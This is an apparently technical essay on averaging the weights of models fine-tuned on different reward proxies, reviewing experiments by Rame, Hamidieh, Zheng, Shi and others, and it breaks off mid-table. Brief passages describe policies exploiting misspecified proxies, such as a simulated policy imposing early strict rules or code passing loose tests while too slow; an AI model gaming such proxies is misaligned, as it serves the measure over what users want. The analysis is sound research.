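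Averaging might still reduce that cost by luck, if the cost happens to correlate with something the proxies measure. Lighter rules, for example, might be both cheaper and more popular. But such a correlation can disappear as policies become more capable. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, the larger policy imposed strict rules early, before there were clear signs of infection. It did well on health and the economy because this kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but strict rules without a visible reason are politically costly.

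When rewards use the wrong measure for the right criterion, averaging the models can correct the problem if the measures err in opposite directions. For example, if one measure of congestion rewards stopping cars on the ramp and another penalises it too heavily, the errors might cancel, but averaging would not remove the error if both measures rewarded it.

**Shared errors** pass through the average at full strength. If every proxy is the sum of a legitimate part $G_i$ and the same unwanted term $s$, then

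$$\sum_i\lambda_i(G_i+s)=\sum_i\lambda_iG_i+s ,$$

because the coefficients sum to 1. Reward models trained on similar human judgements are likely to share errors of this kind, such as a preference for long answers.

Proxies can also contain the same error in different amounts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as $\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is what users really accept and $s$ is a feature rewarded by mistake because of the preference data. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the effort penalty.) If two proxies have the same $s$, and $\alpha$ is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, their equal-weight average has $\alpha=0.8$, and no average exceeds 0.9. If each proxy has its own mistaken feature, such as length for one and a confident tone for the other, the equal-weight average halves the weight on each feature.

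Developers can partly check in advance whether their proxies are sufficient. Hamidieh and colleagues score a small set of outputs with the new reward and subtract each prompt's mean score. They use linear regression to predict these scores from how much each existing policy changed the outputs' log-probabilities. The regression supplies the coefficients, so developers don't have to search for them. Its accuracy on held-out outputs gives a "coverage" score.

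They tested this on 50 cases, each time leaving out one policy and trying to reproduce it by combining the others. They counted a combination as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the missing policy than the reference model was. The combination failed in 3 of 23 cases with high coverage and 15 of 27 with low coverage. When coverage was low, strengthening the combined update didn't close the gap, because the remaining policies lacked the necessary behaviour.

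The same study suggests that luck may help fairly often. Among 20 policies trained with GRPO on different rewards, the changes in log-probability varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. So a combination of existing policies can sometimes reproduce the effect of a reward that no combination of the existing rewards matches. The policies were small language models trained on simple text features such as readability and sentence length, so the pattern may not extend to the criteria users care about most.

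High coverage does not protect against rare exploits. If the new reward scores an unusual output far too highly, and that output is missing from the scored sample, the regression can fit well and still mispredict the result of training on that reward.

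## Experiments that tell the two effects apart

Separating the two effects requires several runs on each of several rewards. Averaging runs that share a reward shows how averaging affects chance variation, and comparing that result with an average across different rewards shows what varying the reward adds. Rame and colleagues made this comparison once, for image captioning.

### Two runs on each of two rewards

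Rame and colleagues took a network that could already caption photographs well and trained it further in four separate runs. Its developers had trained it on human-written captions and then, by reinforcement learning, on CIDEr, a text metric that gives distinctive words more weight. Two of the new runs used BLEU1, the single-word version of BLEU, and two used ROUGE. The runs in each pair differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the random alterations to the images.

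The researchers then averaged these models and plotted each average's BLEU1 score against its ROUGE score. Averaging two runs trained on the same reward mostly reduced variance and covered only a small part of the front. Averaging a BLEU1 model with a ROUGE model covered the range between the two, and linear mode connectivity held despite some randomness between seeds. Finally, they averaged each same-reward pair and interpolated between the two results, which both reduced variance and covered the range between the rewards.

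This fits the theory. Two BLEU1 runs optimize the same reward, so their average stays near that reward's optimum and does little for a user who wants a balance of BLEU1 and ROUGE. The last kind of average contains four runs instead of two, so lower variance should produce some improvement over the two-run averages.

Interpolating a single fine-tuned model with the starting network also covered only a small part of the front. Making the update smaller therefore does not explain the range of the BLEU1–ROUGE averages. Adding a model trained on an equal mix of both rewards improved the front, so averages of the two single-reward models had not reached the best available trade-offs.

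The evidence is limited, however. It comes from one task, and the results appear only as a plot. With only two runs, the variance estimate is also very imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. The comparison shows that only different-reward averaging gives access to the trade-offs between BLEU1 and ROUGE. Because the plotted scores are the training rewards themselves, it does not show that the resulting captions are closer to what people want.

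### Comparisons with reward mixing

Rame and colleagues ran many more experiments with one run per reward. These mostly compare different-reward averaging with reward mixing, so they test whether averaging reaches good trade-offs rather than how it does so.

The text experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model then learned to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with one reward model for completeness and another for faithfulness to the source. Each front's score was its hypervolume, here the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

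| Task | Averaging two models | Reward mixing with several weightings |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions (BLEU1 and ROUGE) | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging was 8% worse on news summaries, 1% better on Reddit posts and equal on captions. The runs were not repeated, so the first two differences may be due to chance.

The other tasks were similarly mixed:

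- The two humanoid policies, one trained without an effort penalty and one with, both started from a policy trained with a small penalty. Their averages balanced speed and caution well, but one model trained on the equal mix was slightly better.
- In locating objects from a description, training on a mix of the rewards for small, medium and large objects gave no improvement over the starting model. The equal-weight average of the three specialists only matched the starting model too, although unequal weights could favour a chosen size.
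- An image generator with 2.2 billion parameters trained on two reward models for visual appeal. Averaging gave a better front than mixing.

The clearest advantage of averaging models was that it needed fewer training runs. Rame and colleagues compared the average reward across users who weight two rewards differently, with all relative weights equally likely. Reward mixing needed many more than two runs to match two averaged models. The averaging coefficients were also easy to choose in captioning, where copying the user's preference weights came close to the best result.

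They also averaged up to five captioning models, each trained on a different metric. Every added model widened the range of metrics on which the average did well, and the average of all five beat the starting network on every metric except CIDEr, the reward that network was originally trained on. But each added model introduced both a new reward and another training run, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

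### Scores that no run trained on

Rame and colleagues also scored the BLEU1–ROUGE averages on metrics that are not weighted sums of the two rewards, because good scores on the training rewards would not show that averaging corrects misspecification. The averages consistently outperformed the two specialists on these metrics. The best coefficients depended on the metric. For BLEU2, which counts matching word pairs, the best average gave most of the weight to the BLEU1 model.

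At least three things could produce this pattern. The specialists' opposite errors may cancel, chance errors may cancel, or the average may do better because it is closer to the starting network. The third explanation is especially plausible for CIDEr, because the starting network had already been trained on CIDEr and specialising in another metric could undo some of that training.

Models trained on mixes of BLEU1 and ROUGE also produced similar curves on the same metrics as the mix varied. Each of those models came from a single run, so no chance errors could cancel between runs. This makes variance reduction a less likely explanation, and balancing the rewards was apparently enough to produce the curves. But a mixed reward can also keep a model closer to its start, since the demands of the two rewards partly offset each other. Scoring a same-reward average and a shortened single model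 on these metrics would narrow down the explanation.

Results on general measures of quality were more modest. Rame and colleagues measured the perplexity of news summaries, which is low when a separate language model can predict the text well. Summaries from the averaged models had perplexity between those of the two original models, so by this measure averaging did not damage the text, but it did not improve on the better model either.

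### Why averaging sometimes beats reward mixing

If averaging only allowed developers to move between policies, it should do about as well as reward mixing. In a few cases it did better, and Rame and colleagues speculate that variance reduction was the reason.

The one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. With errors of +2 and −2, averaging one run on each proxy gave an expected loss of 0.5. A single run on the equal mix has the right target but an expected loss of 1. Averaging two runs on the mix would also give an expected loss of 0.5, so the whole advantage comes from using two runs instead of one.

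The image generator gives the most direct support. One of its reward models, ava, was trained on 250,000 photographs, and the other, cafe, on 3,500 real-life and manga images. The generator trained with cafe as its reward scored poorly on ava. Yet averaging it with the ava-trained generator, at a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, produced a higher ava score than the ava-trained generator achieved alone. Correcting errors in the ava reward cannot explain this, because ava also measured the improvement.

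Variance reduction predicts this kind of result. Put the optimum for ava at 0 and the other model's target a distance $d$ away, with a chance variance of 1 for each run. If the other model has weight $\lambda$, the expected loss on ava is

$$(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2+\lambda^2d^2 .$$

For small $\lambda$, averaging reduces the variance by about $2\lambda$, while the squared bias it adds grows only with $\lambda^2$. Giving the other model a small enough weight therefore always lowers the loss in this example. With $d=2$, the best weight is 1/6, which lowers the loss from 1 to 0.83. At a weight of 1/3, the loss is back to 1.

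The shortened update is another possible explanation, since training on ava might have pushed the model past its best point. The training method was also further from ordinary reinforcement learning than the one in the researchers' text experiments. They generated 10,000 images once, discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned the model on the rest, giving higher-scoring ones more weight.

In captioning, averaging also clearly beat mixing for BLEU4 and ROUGE, two relatively similar rewards. This is also consistent with the conjecture, because when rewards are similar, a second run should still help and averaging should do less harm, since the models are less distant. With conflicting rewards, mixing tended to win. But training on a mix can also fail because of problems such as conflicting gradients or rewards on different scales. A direct test of the conjecture would average two runs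 trained on the mixed reward and see whether the advantage disappears.

### Making a coding reward stricter

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, give a better idea of how large chance effects are. They trained language models to solve competitive-programming problems, where a program has to produce the right answers within time and memory limits. They used six rewards, each of which was 1 if a program passed all the tests up to a certain input length and 0 otherwise. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs under 100 characters, which slow programs can often handle, and the strictest used every test.

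A loose reward of this kind is too narrow in scope. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, then scored every copy on new problems with the full set of tests. For three of the rewards, they repeated training with three seeds. The table shows results for two of these rewards, using a 32-billion-parameter model on hard problems, with the standard deviation between seeds.

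| Result on hard problems | Loose reward (inputs under 1,000 characters) | Strict reward (all tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow or too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

Results under the two rewards differ by about eight standard deviations in the first row and five in the second. These multiples are rough because there are only three seeds, but the gap is too large for seed variation to explain. Averaging several runs on the loose reward should make the rate of slow programs steadier, but the rate should stay around 17% rather than fall to 9%.

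Interpolating between a loosely and a strictly trained model did change the rate. As the strict model's weight increased, the interpolated model gradually produced fewer slow programs and more wrong ones, following the same trade-off as the separately trained models. Interpolation reproduced this trade-off with two training runs instead of six. This held for models that reasoned without tools, models that could run Python, and agents working in a terminal. The runs had no KL penalty and lasted up to 8,000 steps for the 32-billion-parameter model, so interpolation worked under much heavier training than in Rame and colleagues' language experiments.

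A slow program may also contain a bug that the time limit hides. To check this, the researchers gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run and asked a language model to judge those that still did not finish. This reclassified 5% to 32% of the slow programs as "wrong", depending on the reward and setting, but the trade-off remained.

Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated beyond the strict model, for instance by giving it a weight of 2 and the loose model a weight of −1. Extrapolated models produced fewer slow programs than any trained model. On 141 problems that both the strict model and the model with weights of 2 and −1 solved, the extrapolated model's programs also ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27).

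Variance reduction cannot explain this result. If the two runs' chance errors are independent, combining the models with coefficients of 2 and −1 multiplies the variance by $2^2+(-1)^2=5$, whereas averaging them equally halves it. Yet the behaviour moved in the direction the difference between the rewards would predict, so the difference between the two models' weights must be partly due to the rewards.

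The weight difference between the two models probably also includes a good deal of random variation from training. It was spread almost evenly over nearly all of the model's 64 layers, but swapping only the middle 32 between the two models reproduced the full change in behaviour. Much of the difference in the other layers therefore seems to have had little effect, as one would expect if part of it was random.

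The averaged models did not solve more problems overall. On the whole benchmark, the loose and strict rewards both led to a solve rate of about 62%. On hard problems, the rate stayed nearly flat during interpolation and modest extrapolation, then fell with further extrapolation, mainly because answers hit the token limit. Averaging with a strict model thus reduced one symptom of the loose reward but led to more wrong answers.

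Although the rate stayed flat, the models solved different problems. Of the hard problems, 47% were solvable at only some points on the line through the two models. Neighbouring models shared more than 80% of their solved problems, and the most distant ones about 55%. Drawing samples from five of these models instead of only the best one raised the chance of solving a problem within 250 attempts by 3.3%. However, the researchers chose the five using the same problems on which they measured this gain, and the method needs several models at run time.

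### A second run as a yardstick

Hamidieh and colleagues used repeated training to evaluate PoEM, their method of combining existing policies' log-probabilities. For each new reward, they trained a policy and measured how much the combined policy's gain in reward differed from the trained policy's. If training raises the score from 0 to 1 and the combined policy scores 0.8, the error is 0.2. They also trained again with another seed, and the difference between the two runs' scores shows how much error is due to chance.

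The main tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20 rewards for simple text features. The researchers formed 32 combined rewards, each a weighted sum of 2 to 16 of them. In the table, the combined policies use the true weights of the sum, and their updates are rescaled to make up for partial cancellation. The last column shows how often a combined policy was closer in KL divergence to the trained policy than the reference model was.

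| Training method | Median error of the combined policy | Median error of a second run | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.19 | 0.12 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 0.17 | 13 of 32 |

Hamidieh and colleagues repeated GRPO training for only nine of the combined rewards. On those nine, the combined policies and the second runs had the same median error, though the second run was closer for six. So when a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, combining the old policies predicts its score about as well as training again.

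The second run also lets us estimate how much scores vary by chance. If scores are normally distributed, the median gap between two runs is about 0.95 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of around 13% of the gain from training. Differences smaller than that between two averaging methods would be hard to detect with one run of each.

The DPO results show why reward is an incomplete measure. Those combined policies scored close to the trained policies, but most behaved less like them than the reference model did. Two policies can earn the same reward in different ways, and a user may prefer one for reasons the reward leaves out.

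Without rescaling, the combined policies underperformed when a reward mixed more than two features. For mixes of four or more, rescaling closed most of the gap for GRPO and about half of it for DPO. Without rescaling, researchers could mistake an update that is too small for a failure to represent the reward.

### Predicting rewards outside the set

Hamidieh and colleagues then tried rewards that were not weighted sums of the old ones. In the most successful case, they combined five policies trained on smaller reward models to predict a target policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter reward model of the same family. The combined policy matched the target's gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the target than a second training run on the large reward model was.

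Variance reduction could explain how a prediction can be closer to the target run than a repeat of that run is. In the one-dimensional example, if every run varies by chance around the same point with variance 1, the expected squared distance between two single runs is $1+1=2$. Between a single run and an equal-weight average of two others, it is $1+\tfrac12=1.5$. The smaller reward models were similar enough to the large one for this comparison to be relevant. The two policies with the largest weights also reached the target's reward individually, but neither was as close to the target as their combination.

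Combining nine policies trained on reward models from other groups recovered only 60% of the same target's gain, though the result was still closer to the target than any of the nine alone. Sampling 16 answers from the reference model and keeping the one that the large reward model scored highest is simpler and recovered 70%.

The 50 tests of the coverage score used three sets of policies, and each test left out one policy. The table gives the median share of the reward gain that the combinations recovered, and their KL divergence to the left-out policy as a fraction of the reference model's.

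| Set of policies | Gain recovered, high coverage | Gain recovered, low coverage | Relative KL, high coverage | Relative KL, low coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features, GRPO | 55% | 22% | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Text features, DPO | 69% | 29% | 1.28 | 2.01 |
| Ten varied reward models | 60% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.99 |

Higher coverage was associated with better recovery in all three sets, but coverage scores cannot be compared between sets. For four other reward models that largely agreed with one another, coverage was near zero, yet the combinations recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. Coverage is therefore better for ranking the rewards within a set than for deciding whether the combinations can do well on a particular one.

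The ten varied reward models also give a rough estimate of how much choosing the weights adds. Combinations with fitted weights recovered a median of 56% of the gain, compared with 50% for equal weights and 44% for the policy with the largest fitted weight alone. If these differences are real, half of the improvement over that single policy came from combining the policies with equal weights and half from fitting the weights. However, the differences are small and there are only ten cases.

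The equal-weight baseline mixes the policies' predictions as they generate text, so it does not test weight averaging. Hamidieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging adapter weights became less effective as the number of models grew. Their own policies had nearly orthogonal weight updates, and the plain average of ten such updates would be only about a third as long as one of them, which could explain some of the reduced effectiveness. Their results are good evidence that policies trained on different rewards can be combined, but weight averaging adds an approximation error because it replaces an ensemble with one network.

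### The missing experiment

In most of these tests, the "user's reward" is itself a proxy. Rame and colleagues mainly scored models with the reward models or text metrics used to train them, or with related metrics. Hamidieh and colleagues used text features, checks on answers or other reward models as targets. These proxies are easy to measure, but they can share errors with the training rewards. For example, the large reward model in the most successful prediction was trained on the same preference data as the five smaller ones, so matching it cannot reveal errors in those data. The full test suite of Zheng and colleagues is closer to a real goal, at least for programming contests.

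A better test would average equal numbers of runs and use a judge that was not used in training. The one-dimensional example predicts each average's score when every run has a chance variance of 1. The columns give the errors of two proxies, A and B, and the entries are expected losses.

| What goes into the average | Errors +2 and −1 | Errors +2 and +1 | Errors +2 and +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs on A | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
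| Four runs on B | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Two runs on each | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Four runs on an equal mix of A and B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| One run on the mix | 1.25 | 3.25 | 5 |

If the proxies' errors are on opposite sides, averaging two runs on each proxy should beat averaging four runs on either one. If the errors are on the same side, the average across proxies should fall between the two same-reward averages, and if the errors are identical, all three should tie. Comparing two runs on each proxy with one run on the mix would give averaging a lead of 0.75 in every column, even where the proxies' errors are identical, but that lead would come entirely from the extra runs.

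Using different rewards can also lower the runs' covariance and shorten the average's update, which complicates these predictions. The experiment therefore needs single runs as a control, with their updates shortened to match the average's KL divergence. It should also repeat the comparison with $M = 1, 2, 4$ and more runs. Plotting the loss against $1/M$ would show which part of the loss shrinks as runs are added and which part remains.

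The experiment would need far more than two seeds per reward. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per reward, and a difference of 3 points takes 44, according to the calculation in Verma's book. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation, so the experiment would need a quarter as many averages but the same total number of runs. Comparing four same-size averages, with 16 runs for each, would take 64 runs. This is feasible for small models, since Hamidieh and colleagues trained each text-feature policy for only 28 steps with GRPO.

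The standard deviation has to come from separate runs. Verma warns against using the variation between prompts or between steps of one run instead. All six of Mendi and Bent's runs, for example, had a statistically significant effect relative to their own controls, but the effects differed in sign.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) provides a useful template. It studies reward functions written by a language model and splits the variance in the trained policies' performance $J$ into two parts:

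$$\mathrm{Var}(J)=\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[J\mid f]\big)+\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(J\mid f)\big].$$

The first term is the variation between reward functions $f$, and the second is the variation between runs on one function. A crossed design with five levels of each factor estimates both terms directly. The study's method for improving reward functions helped more on simple grid-world tasks, where the choice of function mattered more, than on simulated robots, where training varied more. A similar design for weight averaging would show how much each kind of averaging could gain before any models are averaged.

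Human judges would add their own noise. In slides on rewarded soups, Rame and colleagues put the agreement between preference labellers at about 65%. If each labeller independently reports the right preference with probability $p$, then $p^2+(1-p)^2=0.65$, so $p$ is about 0.77. A policy that is truly better on 60% of prompts would then win only about 55% of comparisons, and detecting its advantage would take more than three times as many comparisons as with perfect judges. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste, which more labels would not remove. The experiment would then need a separate result for each group of users, because the groups would not share one reward.

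## When averaging across rewards falls short

Averaging models fine-tuned on different rewards tends to work less well the more the rewards conflict. Rame and colleagues report two cases in which reward mixing did better, one in image captioning and one in image generation.

### Conflicting rewards

The captioning case combined BLEU1 with METEOR, a text metric that also gives credit for synonyms. METEOR was an outlier among the five captioning metrics, because fine-tuning on it made a model worse on the others. Reward mixing gave better trade-offs between BLEU1 and METEOR than averaging a model fine-tuned on BLEU1 with one fine-tuned on METEOR.

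In visual question answering, however, where a model answers a question about a picture, averages of models fine-tuned for the same two metrics, BLEU1 and METEOR, formed a good Pareto front. This is probably because the answers are very short, so the metrics conflict less. Whether two rewards conflict therefore depends on the task as well as on their formulas.

With the image generator, averaging had beaten mixing on two reward models of visual appeal. Rame and colleagues then added a third reward, a detector that estimates how safe an image is by comparing it with a set of unsafe words. Low-quality images trigger this detector less often, so its score tends to fall as quality rises. With all three rewards, the model trained on a mix scored higher than the average of three models each fine-tuned on one reward. The mixed-reward model was therefore a better compromise between the proxies, but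 users might not prefer its images, because the safety score partly rewards low quality.

Rame and colleagues give two possible explanations for why averaging across rewards can fall short. Opposed rewards may push the models' weights so far apart that linear mode connectivity no longer holds. Alternatively, very different rewards may have very different curvatures, and the bound in Lemma 3 on the loss from averaging grows with the ratio of those curvatures.

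These explanations predict different scores for the averaged model. If connectivity breaks, some averages should score below the straight line between the two specialists' scores. Under Lemma 3, an average can't score below that line, because the quadratic rewards the lemma assumes are concave; it only falls short of the best possible model.

Lemma 3 also implies that when two rewards have equal curvature, some average of the two models is optimal, however far apart the rewards peak. Conflict alone therefore doesn't make averaging fall short, and the second explanation works only if the conflicting rewards are also sensitive to different directions in weight space.

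The proposed remedy is to combine weight averaging with training on mixed rewards. In captioning, adding a model trained on an equal mix of BLEU1 and ROUGE improved the Pareto front. The Taylor argument suggests that if this model lies halfway between the two specialists, each interpolation covers half the distance, which cuts the largest error to about a quarter.

Rame and colleagues demonstrated this only for BLEU1 and ROUGE, where averaging already did as well as mixing. For the image generator, they suggest but did not test training one model on a mix of all three rewards, specialising a copy of it on each reward, and averaging the copies.

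### A counterexample to any general guarantee

Averaging fine-tuned models can fail to produce the best model even when training is perfect. Shi and colleagues prove this using a network small enough to check by hand.

The model chooses among three answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. There are three rewards, and reward $i$ is 1 for answer $i$ and 0 for the other two. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for reward $i$ has a logit of 1 for answer $i$ and 0 for the others.

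In the network, each answer's logit is the product of two weights, $u_i v_i$, and the other connections have zero weight throughout. The specialist for reward $i$ has $u_i=v_i=1$ and zeros everywhere else, which makes it exactly optimal. Averaging the three specialists with coefficients $\lambda_i$ gives $u_i=v_i=\lambda_i$, so the averaged network's logits are $\lambda_i^2$.

Now take a user whose preference weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal policy for this user has these same numbers as its logits, and adding a constant $t$ to all three changes nothing. An optimal average would therefore need

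$$\lambda_1^2=t,\qquad \lambda_2^2=t+\tfrac13,\qquad \lambda_3^2=t+\tfrac23 .$$

Since $t$ can't be negative, $\lambda_2$ is at least 0.577 and $\lambda_3$ is at least 0.816. Together they add up to at least 1.39, but the coefficients of an average must sum to 1, so no average of the specialists is optimal for this user.

The example refutes the claim that averages of individually optimal models always include the optimum for a weighted sum of their rewards. It says nothing about how much averaging usually loses. In this case, the loss is modest:

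| Policy | Loss compared with the user's optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.037 |
| Specialist for the third reward | 0.039 |
| Average with the preference weights as coefficients | 0.0047 |
| Best average (coefficients 0, 0.30 and 0.70) | 0.0043 |

The best average achieves 88% of the possible gain over the reference model, while the model fine-tuned only for the reward this user values most does slightly worse than the reference model.

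The remaining loss comes from the shortened update. The all-zero network produces the reference policy, so it can serve as the starting point. Adding 0.577 times the second specialist's update and 0.816 times the third's gives exactly the optimal policy. Rewarded soups doesn't allow these coefficients because they sum to 1.393, and it requires a sum of 1.

The all-zero start is also unusually bad for averaging. A product of two weights has no first-order term there, so the Taylor argument doesn't help even when the models are very close. Suppose instead that the shared start has every $u_i=1$ and every $v_i=0$, which gives the same reference policy, and that each specialist raises its own $u_i$ and $v_i$ by equal amounts. The coefficients for an optimal policy then have to sum to 1.17 when $\beta=1$, but only to 1.04 when $\beta=10$, which keeps the specialists closer to the start. So the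 counterexample doesn't rule out averaging being nearly optimal when the weights stay close together, which is the setting that Rame and colleagues use to justify their method.

Shi and colleagues also made averaging work noticeably worse for two real language models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. Before averaging, they reversed the sign of two sets of attention matrices in the last two layers of one model. The signs cancel when the network multiplies the matrices, so that model's own outputs stayed the same. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to flip signs like this, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

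*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis that the counterexample refutes, and argues that existing methods do not reach the Pareto front. Its method maximises one objective while keeping the others above set minimums, for example making a model as helpful as possible without letting its safety drop below a threshold. This suits users who find it easier to name a minimum than to interpret weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe".

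However, the policy that solves their problem is also optimal for a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that the training procedure finds. Setting minimums is therefore another way of setting the weights, and changing the minimums requires more training. Their language-model experiments compare the method with several other multi-objective methods, but not with weight averaging.

### Training on mixtures before averaging

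*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of adding mixed-reward models into a complete method. It trains each model on a mixture in which one dominant reward gets a share $\gamma$ and the other rewards split the rest equally. With two rewards and $\gamma=0.6$, one model trains on $0.6R_1+0.4R_2$ and the other on $0.4R_1+0.6R_2$.

The merging coefficients have to account for these mixtures. For a user who gives the first reward a preference weight of $\mu$, the coefficient of the model in which that reward dominates is

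$$\lambda=\frac{\mu-(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma-1},$$

and the other model gets $1-\lambda$. With $\gamma=0.6$, a user with $\mu=0.5$ gets the midpoint, and a user with $\mu=0.6$ gets the first model alone.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that has only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two quadratic rewards:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2 .$$

The first reward peaks at $(1,1)$ and the second at $(3,-1)$. For a user who weights them equally, the optimum is at $(2,-0.6)$. It is closer to the second peak in the $y$ direction because $r_2$ is four times as steep in that direction. Plain averaging of the two specialists gives $(2,0)$.

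Training on the mixtures instead gives models at $(2.2,-0.71)$ and $(1.8,-0.45)$. Their midpoint is about $(2,-0.58)$, almost exactly at the optimum. Both models already reflect the difference in steepness, since each was trained on a reward close to the user's.

Part of the improvement comes from using fixed coefficients as the baseline. The user's reward is −3.5 at $(2,0)$ and −2.6 at the optimum. Someone who could measure the user's reward and search along the line between the original specialists would find a point where the reward is −2.86, which recovers 71% of the gap without any mixed-reward training. The mixtures recover nearly all of the gap without a search.

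The method does less well for users with extreme preferences. If $\gamma=0.6$ and a user cares only about $r_1$, the formula gives coefficients of 3 and −2, so the merged model lies far outside the range between the two trained models. The table shows the example's results for different values of $\gamma$. The last column assumes that the two runs' chance errors are independent and equally large.

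| What each model trains on | User's reward, equal preferences (best possible −2.60) | User's reward, $r_1$ only (best possible 0) | Chance variance for the $r_1$-only user, relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward each | −3.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtures, 80% and 20% | −2.66 | −0.50 | 1.9 |
| Mixtures, 60% and 40% | −2.60 | −0.87 | 13 |

Mixing the rewards more evenly thus improves the middle of the front but worsens its ends. A developer who expects users with extreme preferences could also keep the single-reward models.

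For language models, Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume as the area the front covers, so here higher is better. The assistant and summary experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the question-answering experiments used the much smaller T5-large.

| Task | Rewards | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Helpful, harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 | 17% |
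| Assistant | Helpful, humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 | 11% |
| Reddit summaries | Faithful, preferred by people | 0.61 | 1.12 | 84% |
| Long answers | Factual, relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 | 25% |
| Long answers | Complete, relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Long answers | Factual, complete | 0.17 | 0.20 | 18% |

The percentages depend on the point from which the area is measured, so they can't be compared between tasks. But the direction of the result is fairly well supported. Bone Soup also beat rewarded soups with three random seeds on the question-answering task, and GPT-4 preferred its answers in the test of factuality against relevance. No people evaluated the results.

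Merging the mixed-reward models with the user's preference weights as coefficients did worse than rewarded soups for one of the three question-answering pairs and only slightly better for the other two, even though these models are better starting points for merging. The coefficients only interpolate between the two models, so when the models are closely related, the merged models cover only a small part of the front.

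Bone Soup also lengthens the merged model's update by 10% to 50%, with the amount chosen on validation data. This lengthening improved the front in a test on helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarded soups has no such step, so some of its disadvantage may be due to its shorter updates.

Training on mixtures was also more stable. With factuality as the only reward, the policy's KL divergence rose quickly and training had to stop early. Mixtures weighted mostly toward factuality allowed longer training and produced a more factual model, even though they gave factuality less weight. The single-reward models had therefore not reached their own optima, a training failure that neither Lemma 3 nor the counterexample covers. Making single-reward training more stable should narrow the gap.

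To choose $\gamma$, Xie and colleagues tried three values for each reward, training for 20% of the usual steps each time. With two rewards, this adds the equivalent of 1.2 full training runs to the two that rewarded soups requires.

### Merging before the models drift apart

The iterative method of Ghari and colleagues also tries to improve the models that go into the merge. It merges and restarts the runs every $m$ steps, on the argument that specialists merge badly once they have drifted too far apart.

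The example with two parameters offers a simple test of this argument. Suppose that each run takes $m$ steps of gradient descent on its own reward, with a learning rate of 0.05, before an equal-weight merge. After many rounds, the merged model settles at $x=2$ and the following value of $y$:

| Steps between merges | Final $y$ (optimum −0.60) | Loss compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 0 |
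| 2 | −0.54 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.72 |
| One merge, after full training | 0 | 0.90 |

Frequent merging does help, as the argument predicts. But in this example, the distance between the specialists' optima doesn't cause an error where the rewards have the same curvature. The optima are equally far apart in $x$ and $y$, yet the value of $x$ is correct however rarely the runs merge. Only the value of $y$ is wrong, because the second reward has greater curvature in that direction and its run gets closer to its own peak within $m$ steps.

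In real networks, distance between models can also hurt averaging by making the Taylor approximation less accurate. But the tests of linear mode connectivity found no simple link between distance and failure, so the best way to tell whether models are too far apart is to score a few interpolated models.

Developers who merge frequently also lose the main convenience of rewarded soups. The coefficients affect every round of training, so developers have to choose them in advance and train again for a user with different preferences. They must keep the runs synchronised too. If they only need to serve one set of preferences, plain reward mixing is simpler.

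### Combining outputs instead of weights

Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding combines the specialists' predictions without changing the models' parameters. For each new token, it runs all the specialists, sums their log-probabilities weighted by the user's preferences, and picks the token with the highest total. Like PoEM, it relies on the geometric-mean identity and avoids the error from replacing several networks with one.

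The specialists can differ in architecture and size, provided they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. With most of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45% of a set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. It scored 44% on school mathematics, above the coding model's 33% but below the general-feedback model's 49.5%.

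This combination takes extra compute every time it is used, because it runs 33 billion parameters for each token, nearly five times as many as the coding model. With $n$ specialists of equal size, decoding takes about $n$ times the compute of an averaged network, and the server has to keep all $n$ in memory. Low-rank adapters on a shared model reduce the memory needed, but each adapted model still has to process every token.

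Shi and colleagues compared decoding against weight averaging for an assistant trained separately to be helpful, harmless and humorous, using ten settings of the reward weights. The scores below are the weighted sums of the three rewards.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Multi-objective decoding | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
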